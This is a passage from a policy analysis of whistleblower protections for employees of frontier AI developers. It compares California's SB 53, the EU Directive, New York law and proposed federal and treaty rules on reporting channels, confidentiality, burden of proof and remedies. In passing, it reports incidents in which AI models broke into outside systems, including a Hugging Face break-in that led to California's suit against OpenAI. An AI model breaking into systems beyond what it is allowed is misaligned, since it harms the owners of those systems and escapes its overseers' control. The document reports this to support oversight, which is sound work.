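The Act also does not define "reasonable". LawAI worries that a company could put the channel under its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or under an executive who might be the subject of a report. Ganz and Koch would keep the channel independent of both management and the legal team, preferably under the board, and would let staff write to the board directly.

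The EU Directive requires internal channels at companies with 50 or more workers. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days, have an impartial person or department follow it up, and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. An engineer who files a report might wait up to about 97 days for feedback.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, treats whistleblowing as part of a healthy risk culture. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but signatories can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter gives examples of a healthy risk culture, which include telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against those who give authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe. This is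 broader than the Directive because it covers risks as well as breaches. But signatories make their promises to the Commission, and an employee whom a signatory dismissed would probably still need a statute to sue under.

### Reporting to an authority

In California, the engineer could call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which SB 53 opens to covered employees reporting catastrophic risks. Under section 1102.7 of the state's labour code (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*), the Attorney General must refer calls to "the appropriate government authority" for review and possible investigation. That authority is easy to identify when a restaurant withholds wages, but much harder to identify when an AI model is dangerous, and SB 53 does not name one.

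An employee might instead report to the Office of Emergency Services, which must take reports of critical safety incidents from the public and developers. But the Act's list of protected recipients omits that office. As LawAI notes, California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a breach. She would probably have no protection if she warned the office about a danger that broke no law. LawAI also doubts that the list's "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

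SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to acknowledge a report or reply to the person who made it. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised totals each year, but only for reports the office has reviewed. The totals could therefore be reassuringly low even if many reports were still unreviewed.

*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, opened its own reporting channel in late November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can report in any official EU language and attach documents. They can stay anonymous while using a secure inbox to follow the case and answer questions. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* also promises a high standard of confidentiality and documented procedures to protect identities,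 but it gives no deadline for replies and no figures on use.

The tool opened about eight months before the Directive began to protect people who report breaches of the AI Act, a delay that Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) mentioned at the launch. Before that protection began, people who used the tool might have had only its anonymity to protect them from their employers.

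The Directive requires national authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days, unless the reporter asks them not to or a reply could expose her. They must give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases, telling her what they have done or plan to do, and why. They can meet this deadline without having decided anything, but they must later tell her the final result. An authority that receives a report outside its remit must pass it securely to the right one. These rules bind the member states' authorities, not the AI Office, so an engineer who used the Commission's tool could not count on the same timetable.

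On 17 September 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity* (Gurrieri, 2026) reported that New York Attorney General Letitia James had urged workers to come forward about dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development. Workers can use a confidential portal. A law firm's note on Mondaq lists the laws her office could enforce in response to such reports, including the state's data-security law, a federal law against computer hacking, and the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier developers, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

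### Confidential and anonymous reports

In a confidential report, the recipient knows the reporter's name and must keep it secret. In an anonymous report, the recipient never learns it.

Confidential reporting lets an investigator call the engineer back, judge how much she knows and later confirm that she reported, which may help her if she sues. But she has to trust the office with her identity, and the office may be unable to keep it secret. *Who is a “Whistleblower”?*, a guidance page from a California regulator, warned that the regulator's staff did not have final control over whether an informant's identity stayed confidential, because a court could decide that revealing it was in the public interest.

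California's section 1102.7 requires officials to keep the caller's identity in confidence "during the initial review", so LawAI is slightly too harsh in describing the state's external channels as having no confidentiality requirement. The section does not specify what happens once a full investigation begins. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests, so neither journalists nor the company can obtain them that way.

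The Attorney General may still pass a report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The Act does not list the reporter's identity among these considerations, although it does protect it in the yearly totals.

Under Article 16 of the EU Directive, nobody may reveal a whistleblower's identity to anyone except the staff authorised to handle reports, unless she explicitly consents. The rule also covers any information that could reveal who she is. Disclosure is allowed where the law requires it in an investigation or court case, for example so that an accused person can mount a defence, but officials must normally warn her first and explain why in writing. Member states must penalise people who break the rule.

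Anonymous whistleblowers don't have to rely on officials to keep their identity secret, but their reports can stall. According to the California guidance, staff might struggle to continue if the first information was too thin and the whistleblower had left no contact details. The AI Office's two-way inbox solves much of this problem. The Directive lets each member state decide whether its authorities must accept anonymous reports, but anonymous whistleblowers who are later identified have the same protection as anyone else. A later section covers the evidence on whether anonymity produces more reports.

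An engineer may be identifiable even if she leaves her name off a report. Suppose her report explains how training runs from two projects are connected. Her company has 4,000 employees, of whom 60 can read the training logs. Eight of those can also load saved models, and only two of the eight worked on both projects. The company could infer that one of those two wrote the report. It may not even need to, because its computers probably record who opened which file and when.

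LawAI expects companies to be able to identify many internal reporters, particularly if only covered employees can use the channel, and notes that SB 53 does not expressly forbid companies from trying. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, legislators narrowed the protected group to certain safety roles in early September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. They may not have intended it, but a smaller protected group also makes each anonymous reporter easier to identify.

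Regulators can make the source harder to guess by requesting more records than they need. If an inspector asks for the log entries of exactly two runs, the company will know that someone has talked, whereas a request for every training record from the past six months could be routine. The broader request takes longer to process and needs more staff. A law can also forbid employers from trying to identify a whistleblower, and it can protect colleagues whom the employer wrongly suspects, as Ganz and Koch recommend. Otherwise a company that suspected two engineers could dismiss both, and the one who had reported nothing might have no claim.

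Some evidence, such as a model's working instructions for a biological weapon, is too dangerous to keep in an ordinary inbox. When developers report on the risks of using models internally, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to protect those reports from intruders and limit access to staff who need to know. The Act does not require this for employees' reports, which could contain far more sensitive detail than a company's own summary.

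An authority could reduce the danger by taking a report in two stages. The whistleblower would first describe the finding and where the company keeps the records, perhaps including a cryptographic fingerprint of the relevant file. A cleared specialist would then examine the model's answers on a computer with no outside connection, or at the company's premises if the authority has the power to inspect them. The hazardous text would never pass through a public web form, and a break-in at the authority would expose less.

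### Whether the authority can act

If an employee's report shows a breach of SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for the Act's civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation for large developers. LawAI finds that if a report reveals a danger but no breach, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene, the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make the company change course, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction. California could therefore protect an employee who reports a danger to an office that could do little about it.

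Since LawAI wrote in early 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta has tested the limits of his powers. In August his office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and on 29 September it subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 15 November he sued OpenAI. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

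State attorneys general have generally relied on broad consumer protection laws in AI cases, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). A state may therefore be able to act against some dangers even where it has no specific AI rule. The OpenAI case is weaker evidence about early warnings, because the break-in had already happened and been public for months before the suit. An employee who foresees an accident gives the Attorney General much less to plead, but her report could help the office decide which records to subpoena.

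The EU has almost the opposite problem. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks and, if it finds serious concerns, require the developer to reduce the risks or restrict the model. But the EU Directive protects employees who report breaches, and a danger alone may not be a breach. In practice, dangers and breaches overlap a lot. Developers of the most capable models have a legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee can often describe an uncontrolled danger as a failure of that duty, though she has to think of it that way before she reports.

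Officials who read the report also need to understand it. An official who cannot tell a saved model from a fresh one will see two lawful runs in the engineer's logs. Ganz and Koch therefore want every receiving agency to have technical AI expertise, or ready access to it. Bonta is building such expertise in his office through a programme on AI oversight, accountability and regulation, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*.

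New York announced its own specialist unit on 17 November, two months after it asked workers for reports. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise for other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). It was still hiring lawyers in late November, so the first people to use the portal may have had to wait for someone who could assess their evidence.

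### Whether employees should have to report internally first

Employers want to hear about a problem before a regulator does. The law firm's note on Mondaq advised AI companies to check that staff have meaningful ways to raise concerns internally "before seeking external remedies". In many cases, employees also have good reasons to report internally first. If a colleague had simply mislabelled the second run, the company could correct the entry within an hour, while a regulator might need weeks to understand what had happened. Internal reports also keep trade secrets inside the company and save small authorities from handling easy cases.

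These are poor reasons for a legal duty to report internally first, because lawmakers cannot know in advance which violations are honest mistakes. If a manager deliberately ordered a training run split across projects, an internal report warns him, and he can rename the projects, delete the saved model and check who has been reading the logs. Deliberate violations would matter most under a treaty, and the run continues while the company investigates itself.

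The European Commission's 2018 proposal would have required most people to report internally before going to an authority. The European Parliament resisted, and the final EU Directive lets people go straight to an authority. Member states must still encourage internal reporting where the organisation can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation. California also leaves the choice to the employee.

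New York law is stricter than its Attorney General's appeal might suggest. Section 740 protects a report to a public body only if the employee first made a good-faith effort to notify her employer. The exceptions include an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety, and a reasonable belief that telling a supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence. An engineer who went straight to the portal would probably rely on the second exception, but section 740 would protect her only if she persuaded a court, after losing her job, that the exception applied.

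US federal securities law can discourage employees from reporting internally first. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, reported suspected violations to senior managers, and the company dismissed him before he had told the SEC. In 2018 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the anti-retaliation rule in the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, did not cover him because it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. A company lawyer would therefore struggle to advise staff to use the internal channel first.

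The SEC's reward programme shows how a law can encourage internal reports without requiring them. An employee who reports internally has 120 days to take the same information to the SEC, which then treats it as if she had submitted it on the date of her internal report. The SEC has said that roughly four in five of the company insiders it rewarded had first raised their concerns internally or knew that the company was already aware. Reward recipients are not typical whistleblowers, but the figure suggests that most employees will tell their employer without a legal duty to do so.

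### Going public

Under Article 15 of the EU Directive, a person who publishes information about a breach keeps her protection if she has already reported it to an authority and nobody took appropriate action within the deadline. She can also go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. The same applies if reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation or has little prospect of success, for example because the company could destroy evidence or the authority is colluding with it.

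The first condition gives authorities some reason to meet the deadlines, because a report they ignore for three months may end up in the press. The condition resembles the fourth promise that "Right to Warn" asked of AI companies in 2024, except that employees in the EU can enforce it in court.

LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. Ganz and Koch accept that international best practice protects public disclosure in grave cases, but they do not recommend such protection for American laws because they consider it unprecedented there. They are roughly right about the lack of precedent for private companies. In 2011, a federal appeals court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not protect two Boeing auditors who had spoken to a newspaper.

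Federal employees have more freedom to disclose publicly. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal the government had fired for telling a reporter that it was cutting protection on overnight flights during a hijacking alert. So American law can protect public disclosure in some circumstances, even on a subject as sensitive as aviation security.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher at Anthropic, went public without using any of these channels. He announced that he was leaving the industry and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead without acting responsibly. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reports that his allegations spread on X. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, wrote there that Coxon was "correct" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10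 percent. Members of Congress from both parties, including some who rarely take a strong position on AI, called for new rules. TheWrap's *Rob Bonta* reported that by the end of the month Bonta was calling AI companies "a top priority for our office".

Coxon's statement was one of several causes. OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules the same week, and several incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems were already public. But a confidential hotline call seems very unlikely to have had a similar effect on Congress.

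Coxon's statement would probably have had no protection under either model law. Even in a report to an authority, an accusation that two companies are behaving irresponsibly may not show the "specific and substantial danger" that SB 53 requires. The Directive would require information about a breach of listed EU law. Someone who has resigned cannot be fired, so his main legal risks would have come from confidentiality or non-disparagement terms. A colleague who publicly agreed with him and stayed had more to lose. California's limits on employers' control over their staff's political activities might help such a colleague, but they do not specifically address AI safety warnings.

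Much of this speech may not need whistleblower law. Coxon gave an opinion about an industry, which a ban on contracts that forbid criticism would probably protect best. Companies have a stronger objection to an engineer publishing the logs of the split run, because that would reveal confidential evidence. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that developers had worried about trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them "in public or in private". The Directive's conditions partly address these concerns, since they normally give an authority the first chance to act.

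### What a treaty clause would have to settle

A treaty should require each state to name an authority to receive reports and tell the treaty body which one it has chosen. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to designate a national authority and notify the organisation that administers the convention. Article 13 of the UN Convention against Corruption requires states to make their anti-corruption bodies known to the public and, where appropriate, let people report to them anonymously. The United States, China and Britain have all accepted that duty, so a similar one for AI should not be impossible to negotiate.

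The clause should also protect an employee who reports to the wrong office. The named authority would need the power to demand records and the staff to review them, but an employee cannot check for either before she reports. If she sends evidence to the Office of Emergency Services that should have gone to the Attorney General, the office should forward it and she should keep her protection. The EU Directive already requires such forwarding.

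The treaty could provide that "a person may report to the employer or to the designated authority, in any order, with the same protection". This would rule out both the New York condition and the gap in protection that Somers faced. States could still encourage internal reporting through rewards or guidance.

The EU's deadlines would be a reasonable minimum for most reports, but they are too slow for a training run that lasts 74 days. The treaty could add an urgent track for violations in progress, in which the authority acknowledges the report within a day and decides within a week whether to order the company to preserve its records. Such an order commits the authority to little if the report is mistaken, and it prevents a guilty company from destroying the records, which would be its most damaging response. However, an order served a week after an internal complaint may reveal that someone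 has reported, so the reporter should have a say in whether the authority uses the urgent track.

Confidentiality is easier to write into a clause because Article 16 of the Directive already provides good wording. A treaty could copy its protection for information from which others could deduce who made a report, and add a ban on employers trying to find out. Public disclosure will be harder to agree on. American negotiators would probably resist a general right to publish, and China might well resist more strongly. Both might accept a narrower rule that lets an employee who has had no answer by the deadline say publicly that she reported a suspected treaty violation, and when, without revealing technical details. That would put pressure on the authority to reply while protecting the company's secrets.

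## Proving retaliation and repairing the harm

An employee who loses her job after making a report has to persuade a court that the report was a reason for the dismissal. Managers rarely write this down. The company can point to a missed deadline or a colleague's complaint, and sometimes that will be the true explanation. Most of the evidence of its motives is in messages and personnel files, which she can't open once the company closes her account. Under at-will employment the company needs no good reason to dismiss her, so she loses if she has to prove everything and the evidence is evenly balanced. The burden of proof therefore often decides the case.

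### SB 53's test

SB 53 divides the burden of proof. The employee must first show by a "preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not) that her report was a contributing factor in the company's action against her, though not necessarily the main one. If she succeeds, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had not reported. California judges tell juries that this standard means "highly probable".

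Suppose the engineer who found the split training run tells the Attorney General, and her manager finds out. Two months later the company dismisses her in a round of job cuts. She can show that her reviews were good and that the manager added her name to the layoff list the day after he learned of her report. That would probably satisfy her part of the test. The company could still win by producing a layoff list dated before her report that included her.

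The standard of proof matters most in close cases. Imagine that the judge, after hearing everyone, thinks it 60 percent likely that the company would have dismissed her anyway. If she had to prove that the report cost her the job, she would lose, because the judge puts that at only 40 percent. Under SB 53 she would win, because 60 percent falls well short of highly probable. (Courts do not actually put numbers on these standards.)

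The wording comes from California's general whistleblower law, and a case against the paint manufacturer PPG shows its effect. Wallen Lawson, a PPG salesman, reported that his supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint in the wrong colours so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a shop. PPG dismissed him, citing poor sales. A federal trial court required Lawson to prove that this reason was a pretext, and ruled for PPG. In 2022 California's Supreme Court held that he did not have to disprove the company's reason, because the statute requires the company to prove it.

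The test covers only the cause of the dismissal. The employee must still show that the law covers her and that she had reasonable cause for her report. An anonymous reporter may also struggle with her part of the test, since her manager can say he didn't know who had reported. According to LawAI, California's general law reverses the burden in the same way for other staff who report a breach of SB 53.

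### Presuming retaliation

Under Article 21(5) of the EU Directive, an employee has to establish only that she made a report and suffered harm at work. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds".

California has a narrower presumption, created by a 2023 law, SB 497. Gitau and colleagues explain that it treats action against an employee within 90 days of her report as retaliation unless the employer rebuts this. They would add the same rule to AWPA, the federal bill. Section 1107.1, SB 53's whistleblower provision, does not include the presumption, so an employee who reported a danger that broke no law may be unable to rely on it.

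| Rule | What the employee must show | What the employer must then show |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Her report probably contributed to the harm | It is highly probable that it would have done the same anyway |
| California's 90-day presumption | She reported, and the employer acted against her within 90 days | The report was not the reason |
| EU Directive, Article 21(5) | She reported and suffered harm | It had duly justified grounds |

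A fixed period is easy to apply, but an employer can wait until day 91 to retaliate. The period would also never end for a safety researcher whose job requires her to file a concern every month, so the company would have to rebut the presumption of retaliation whenever it disciplined her. Companies could fairly object to that, although one that had kept ordinary records of her performance should usually be able to rebut the presumption.

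The EU rule has no time limit, but the Directive does not state how strong the employer's proof must be, so national courts apply their own standards. A treaty could combine the employee's lighter initial burden of proof in Article 21(5) with the company's heavier burden in SB 53. This would mainly disadvantage companies that dismiss a whistleblower for genuine misconduct but have poor records of it, and sometimes the colleagues whom the misconduct hurt.

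### Two disputes at OpenAI

The January 2026 dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, shows how hard motive can be to settle. She had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotic text for verified adults, which Sam Altman had announced the previous October, according to *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* (Thubron, 2026), which relied on Wall Street Journal reporting.

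The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination* reports that OpenAI dismissed the executive after a leave of absence and told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She calls the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI denies that her objections to adult mode played any part.

Sayidali and colleagues use the case to argue that almost no one could prove such a firing was retaliation. A court would first have to find that her objection was a protected report, which is doubtful under SB 53. If it was, useful evidence would include when the colleague complained, who investigated, whether the people who fired her knew of her objections, and how OpenAI had treated other staff accused of similar conduct. The court might find both that the complaint was sincere and that her objections contributed to the firing. Under SB 53, the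 outcome would then depend on whether OpenAI could prove it would have fired her over the complaint alone.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three allege that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found breaches of its policies on sensitive information. It also told reporters that each researcher had broken the rules more than once and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside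 evaluator.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, by phone or in person and never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. If that is true, it might not help him under SB 53, because METR is not an authority or a company official and the Act does not protect what an employee tells it. He would need to show that a protected report, such as a warning to his managers about a catastrophic risk, also contributed.

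Requiring companies to give written reasons for every dismissal would help in both kinds of dispute. It would commit the company to one account before a lawsuit began, and an honest company would have its evidence ready. This would cost little, and a treaty clause could set a deadline for giving the reasons of, say, ten days.

### Keeping the job during the case

A lawsuit can take years, and an employee who wins may by then have lost her profession, her home or her right to live in the country. Courts can order an employer to keep a worker on until they decide the case, but in ordinary disputes they usually refuse, because money can make up for lost wages later.

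SB 53 makes such orders easier to get. According to the text on FindLaw, an employee who has begun a case needs to show only "reasonable cause" to believe that the company violated the section. The court must also consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. An order normally lasts until the case is decided, and the company cannot suspend it by appealing. The company may still discipline or dismiss her for conduct unrelated to the claim, so the two sides may end up disputing its motive again.

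The court has some freedom over what it orders. A company that accuses an employee of leaking might reasonably refuse to restore her access to model weights. A judge might then keep her on the payroll, with her shares still vesting, without restoring that access. This would protect most of what she stands to lose while limiting the risk to the company if its accusation is true.

AWPA has no rule on interim orders, and Gitau and colleagues want to add one. They cite the federal Mine Act, which lets miners who report safety hazards return to work while their cases continue. They also want protection for foreign staff, many of whom may stay in the United States only while an employer sponsors their visa. A worker on the common H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave. Their proposal would let her stay and work for up to two years, renewable while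 her complaint is pending. California cannot offer this, because immigration is a federal matter.

### Back pay, equity and legal fees

A court can order reinstatement, which gives the employee her job back, and back pay, which replaces the earnings she lost in the meantime. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* contrasts California's law with AWPA, which lists both remedies along with damages and legal fees. Section 1107.1 of the California law mentions only fees and court orders, but it leaves all other state remedies available, and LawAI expects an employee who wins to receive damages too.

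Reinstatement may be of limited use to a whistleblower at a frontier developer, since she would return to a small team that had been on the other side of a lawsuit. Financial compensation would then matter more, and much of the money at stake is in shares. Gitau and colleagues, writing for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a policy think tank, put the median pay of Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. These figures are self-reported and therefore only a rough guide.

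On those figures, an engineer who was out of work for two years would lose about $1.1 million. Back pay without equity would be between $480,000 and $620,000. AWPA doubles back pay, which would bring the award to between $960,000 and $1.25 million, close to her whole loss. Gitau and colleagues are more pessimistic, referring to a remedy that covers 20 to 30 percent of the harm. By their pay data, back pay would cover about half even without the doubling, unless the shares gain value before judgment. For cash back pay to cover only a quarter of her loss, the shares would have to grow roughly two- to fourfold, which is quite possible at a fast-growing company.

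Most engineers would not be out of work for two years. Courts normally deduct what a dismissed worker earns elsewhere, so an engineer who soon found a job with a similar salary would receive little back pay. She would still have lost her unvested shares, and a new employer's grant might be worth much less. Unvested equity could therefore be the largest part of her claim, and it is also the part where the law is least settled.

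Judges have treated a fired employee's loss of unvested shares as speculative, partly because nobody knows whether she would have stayed until they vested or what they would have been worth. A California appeals court has also held that stock options are not "wages". Gitau and colleagues would add the words "equity or equity-like compensation" to AWPA's definition of back pay. Rules that void contract terms threatening equity would not protect unvested shares, because vesting normally stops when an employee leaves, whatever the reason. A court could avoid some of the guesswork by ordering the company to issue the shares she would have received, which would be simpler than pricing stock that does not trade on an exchange.

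SB 53 also lets a court order the company to pay a successful employee's legal fees, but the provision does not require an employee who loses to pay the company's. Ganz and Koch recommend this one-way rule. Without it, an employee whose savings are mostly in shares she cannot yet sell might be unable to pay a lawyer.

### Arbitration and deadlines

Many American employment contracts require staff to take disputes to an arbitrator instead of a court. Hearings are usually private, there is no jury, and the losing side has little chance to appeal. The employee may also get fewer of the company's documents, which hurts her most when motive is in dispute. An arbitrator's ruling binds only the parties, so even a series of cases might never settle who counts as a "covered employee" under SB 53.

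SB 53 does not ban these clauses, and California probably could not have banned them on its own. In 2023 a federal appeals court blocked a state law against making arbitration a condition of employment because it conflicted with the Federal Arbitration Act. California can mostly regulate only the procedure of arbitration. The state's Supreme Court held in 2025 that an employer that fails to pay the arbitrator's fees on time can lose the right to arbitrate, but only if the failure was wilful or otherwise inexcusable (Hanson Bridgett, *2026 California Labor and Employment Update*, 2025).

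Congress, however, can bar arbitration clauses, as it did for Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower claims in 2010. AWPA would do the same for AI workers. The United States would therefore have to implement a treaty's ban on forced arbitration through federal law.

Workers with good claims can lose them by missing a short deadline. American workers who suffer retaliation for reporting an ordinary workplace hazard have 30 days to complain under the federal safety statute. SB 53 sets no deadline, so California's general limits probably apply. These are one year for a complaint to the Labor Commissioner and usually three years for a lawsuit based on a statute.

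AWPA allows more time to file a claim. The deadline is six years from the retaliation or three years from discovering the important facts, whichever is later, with a limit of ten years. This would help with blacklisting. If a company secretly warned other employers about an engineer in 2027 and she learned of it in 2032, she could file a claim until 2035. Ganz and Koch would accept a minimum of three years.

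### The cases so far

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and by early December no publicly reported lawsuit appears to have relied on its ban on retaliation. This is weak evidence about how companies behave, because the law is new and protects few people, and some claims may have gone to arbitration or ended in a private settlement. California Attorney General Bonta's November suit against OpenAI, the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), pleads unfair competition and public nuisance rather than retaliation.

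In the closest case, Devin Kim, an early employee of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued xAI and its parent SpaceX in Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026, according to a law firm's account, Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik De Blouw's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim alleges that the co-founder Jimmy Ba rejected his proposals for safety mechanisms and fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. NDTV's *Elon Musk's XAI Accused Of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* reports that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

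Kim lost his job more than three months before SB 53 took effect, so he probably cannot use it. He argues in his suit that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that the company would commit unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. That wording suggests how hard the older, general law is to use, because he has to present a danger as a breach of law. If the case reaches trial, it could still show how a California court applies the two-part test to an AI company, since both laws use that test.

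### Fines and personal liability

California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation. For a company at SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, the fine is

$$\frac{10{,}000}{500{,}000{,}000} = 0.00002 = 0.002\%$$

of a year's revenue, or about ten minutes' income. A company that punished an employee for revealing a false safety statement would face a maximum fine for the punishment one hundred times smaller than SB 53's $1 million maximum for the statement.

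| Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $5 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California's fine for retaliation, $10,000 | 0.002% | 0.0002% |
| SB 53's penalty for other breaches, $1 million | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Fine proposed by Gitau and colleagues, 1% of worldwide revenue | $5 million | $50 million |

LawAI calls the $10,000 fine meagre but also gives the best reply to this comparison, that a company may fear the employee's own lawsuit more than the fine. In the earlier example, two years' lost pay, with equity, is about 110 times the fine, and AWPA's doubling would raise the award to $2.2 million if a court counted the equity. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal messages, and the publicity may put off recruits.

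But even $2.2 million is only 0.04 percent of $5 billion. Gitau and colleagues make a similar point about a payout of $600,000 by a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. The company would also discount the sum by the chance that the employee loses or never sues. If it expected to pay in one case out of ten, the expected cost of dismissing her would be about $220,000. Delaying an important model by a week could easily cost more than that. Private damages therefore may not deter a company with a lot to hide, though they repair the harm much better than the fine does.

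A fine linked to revenue would grow with the company. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can already be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The proposed 1 percent is a maximum, so an official could impose much less for a minor demotion. Deciding who should receive the money is harder. Ganz and Koch would ideally send it to the person harmed, as California does with its fine. That makes sense for $10,000, but the chance of a $50 million award would give dismissed staff a strong reason to bring weak claims. A legislature could let the employee keep enough to cover her full losses and send the rest to the state, or to a fund for other whistleblowers' legal costs.

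Fines on the company do not directly punish the manager who ordered the dismissal. Gitau and colleagues propose up to a year in prison for an individual who knowingly retaliates, and up to five if the employee had reported a substantial and specific danger. The rule would apply to any officer or manager who authorised the act or knowingly took part. Sarbanes-Oxley already made it a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against a person who gives law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence, but the provision does not cover most whistleblowers.

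They expect the threat of prosecution to work mainly as a deterrent, with few cases brought. That is realistic, because a prosecutor must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, and the evidence will seldom be that strong when the motive is disputed. Personal liability would matter most where an executive had put the order to retaliate in writing or lied about the reason. It could also make managers afraid to dismiss anyone who had ever complained. A treaty could reduce that fear by requiring criminal penalties only for knowing retaliation and leaving doubtful cases to the civil courts, where the company carries the burden of proof.

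## Why the same clause protects less in some countries

If a frontier AI treaty said "each state shall prohibit retaliation against people who report violations" and every member copied that sentence into national law, engineers in San Francisco, Berlin and Shanghai would have the same right on paper. The protection each got would still depend on rules the sentence does not cover, such as when employers may dismiss workers in general, which court hears the claim, and how long a foreigner may stay after losing a job.

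### At-will employment and valid reasons

Under at-will employment, an engineer whose report falls outside the whistleblower statute usually has no other protection against dismissal. Montana is the only US state that generally requires good cause for dismissal after a probationary period. Georgia has no general whistleblower law for private employees, so a treaty clause that Congress wrote into federal law would add more protection there than almost anywhere in Europe.

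Most other countries with frontier developers instead require an employer to have a valid reason for dismissal. An engineer there can make the company justify her dismissal in court even if no whistleblower law covers her report. This protection is useful, but the company may argue that the report itself is the valid reason, because employees owe their employer loyalty and discretion.

Brigitte Heinisch, a geriatric nurse in Berlin, repeatedly told her managers that her nursing home had too few staff, and in 2004 she filed a criminal complaint against the company that ran it. The company dismissed her without notice, and a German appeals court upheld the dismissal. In 2011, more than six years after she lost her job, the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had violated her freedom of expression and awarded her €15,000 for distress and costs.

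Rules that require a valid reason for dismissal also tend not to cover other forms of retaliation, and they often apply only after a waiting period. Employees may also receive less money under them. In 2017 a jury in San Francisco awarded almost $11 million to Sanford Wadler, the former general counsel of the laboratory supplier Bio-Rad, who had reported suspected bribery in China. An appeals court later set aside part of the verdict but upheld his claim under California law. An American employee with a good claim under the right statute may therefore receive much more than a German one, while an American colleague whose report falls just outside the statute gets nothing.

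### The law in seven places

The table compares the rules as they stood in early December 2026. Denmark passed its law under the EU Directive six months before the deadline, and Germany passed its law well over a year late.

| Place | When an employer may dismiss | Whom the whistleblower law covers | Who proves the motive | What an employee can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | At will | Employees, but only some safety staff for dangers that break no law | She shows that the report contributed; the company must then show it is highly probable that it would have acted anyway | Damages, court orders, legal fees |
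| US federal law | At will | No general law for private companies | Varies by statute | Varies by statute |
| Denmark | With reasonable cause, once salaried staff have served a year | Almost anyone with a working connection | The company, once she shows a report and harm | Compensation, and usually her job back if she wants it |
| Germany | On grounds the statute accepts, after six months, in firms with more than ten staff | Almost anyone with a working connection | The company, once she shows a report and harm and claims a link | Her job back, and financial losses |
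| United Kingdom | For a fair reason, after two years' service (six months from January 2027) | "Workers", including agency staff and some contractors | The company, except for dismissals in the first two years | Compensation without a cap |
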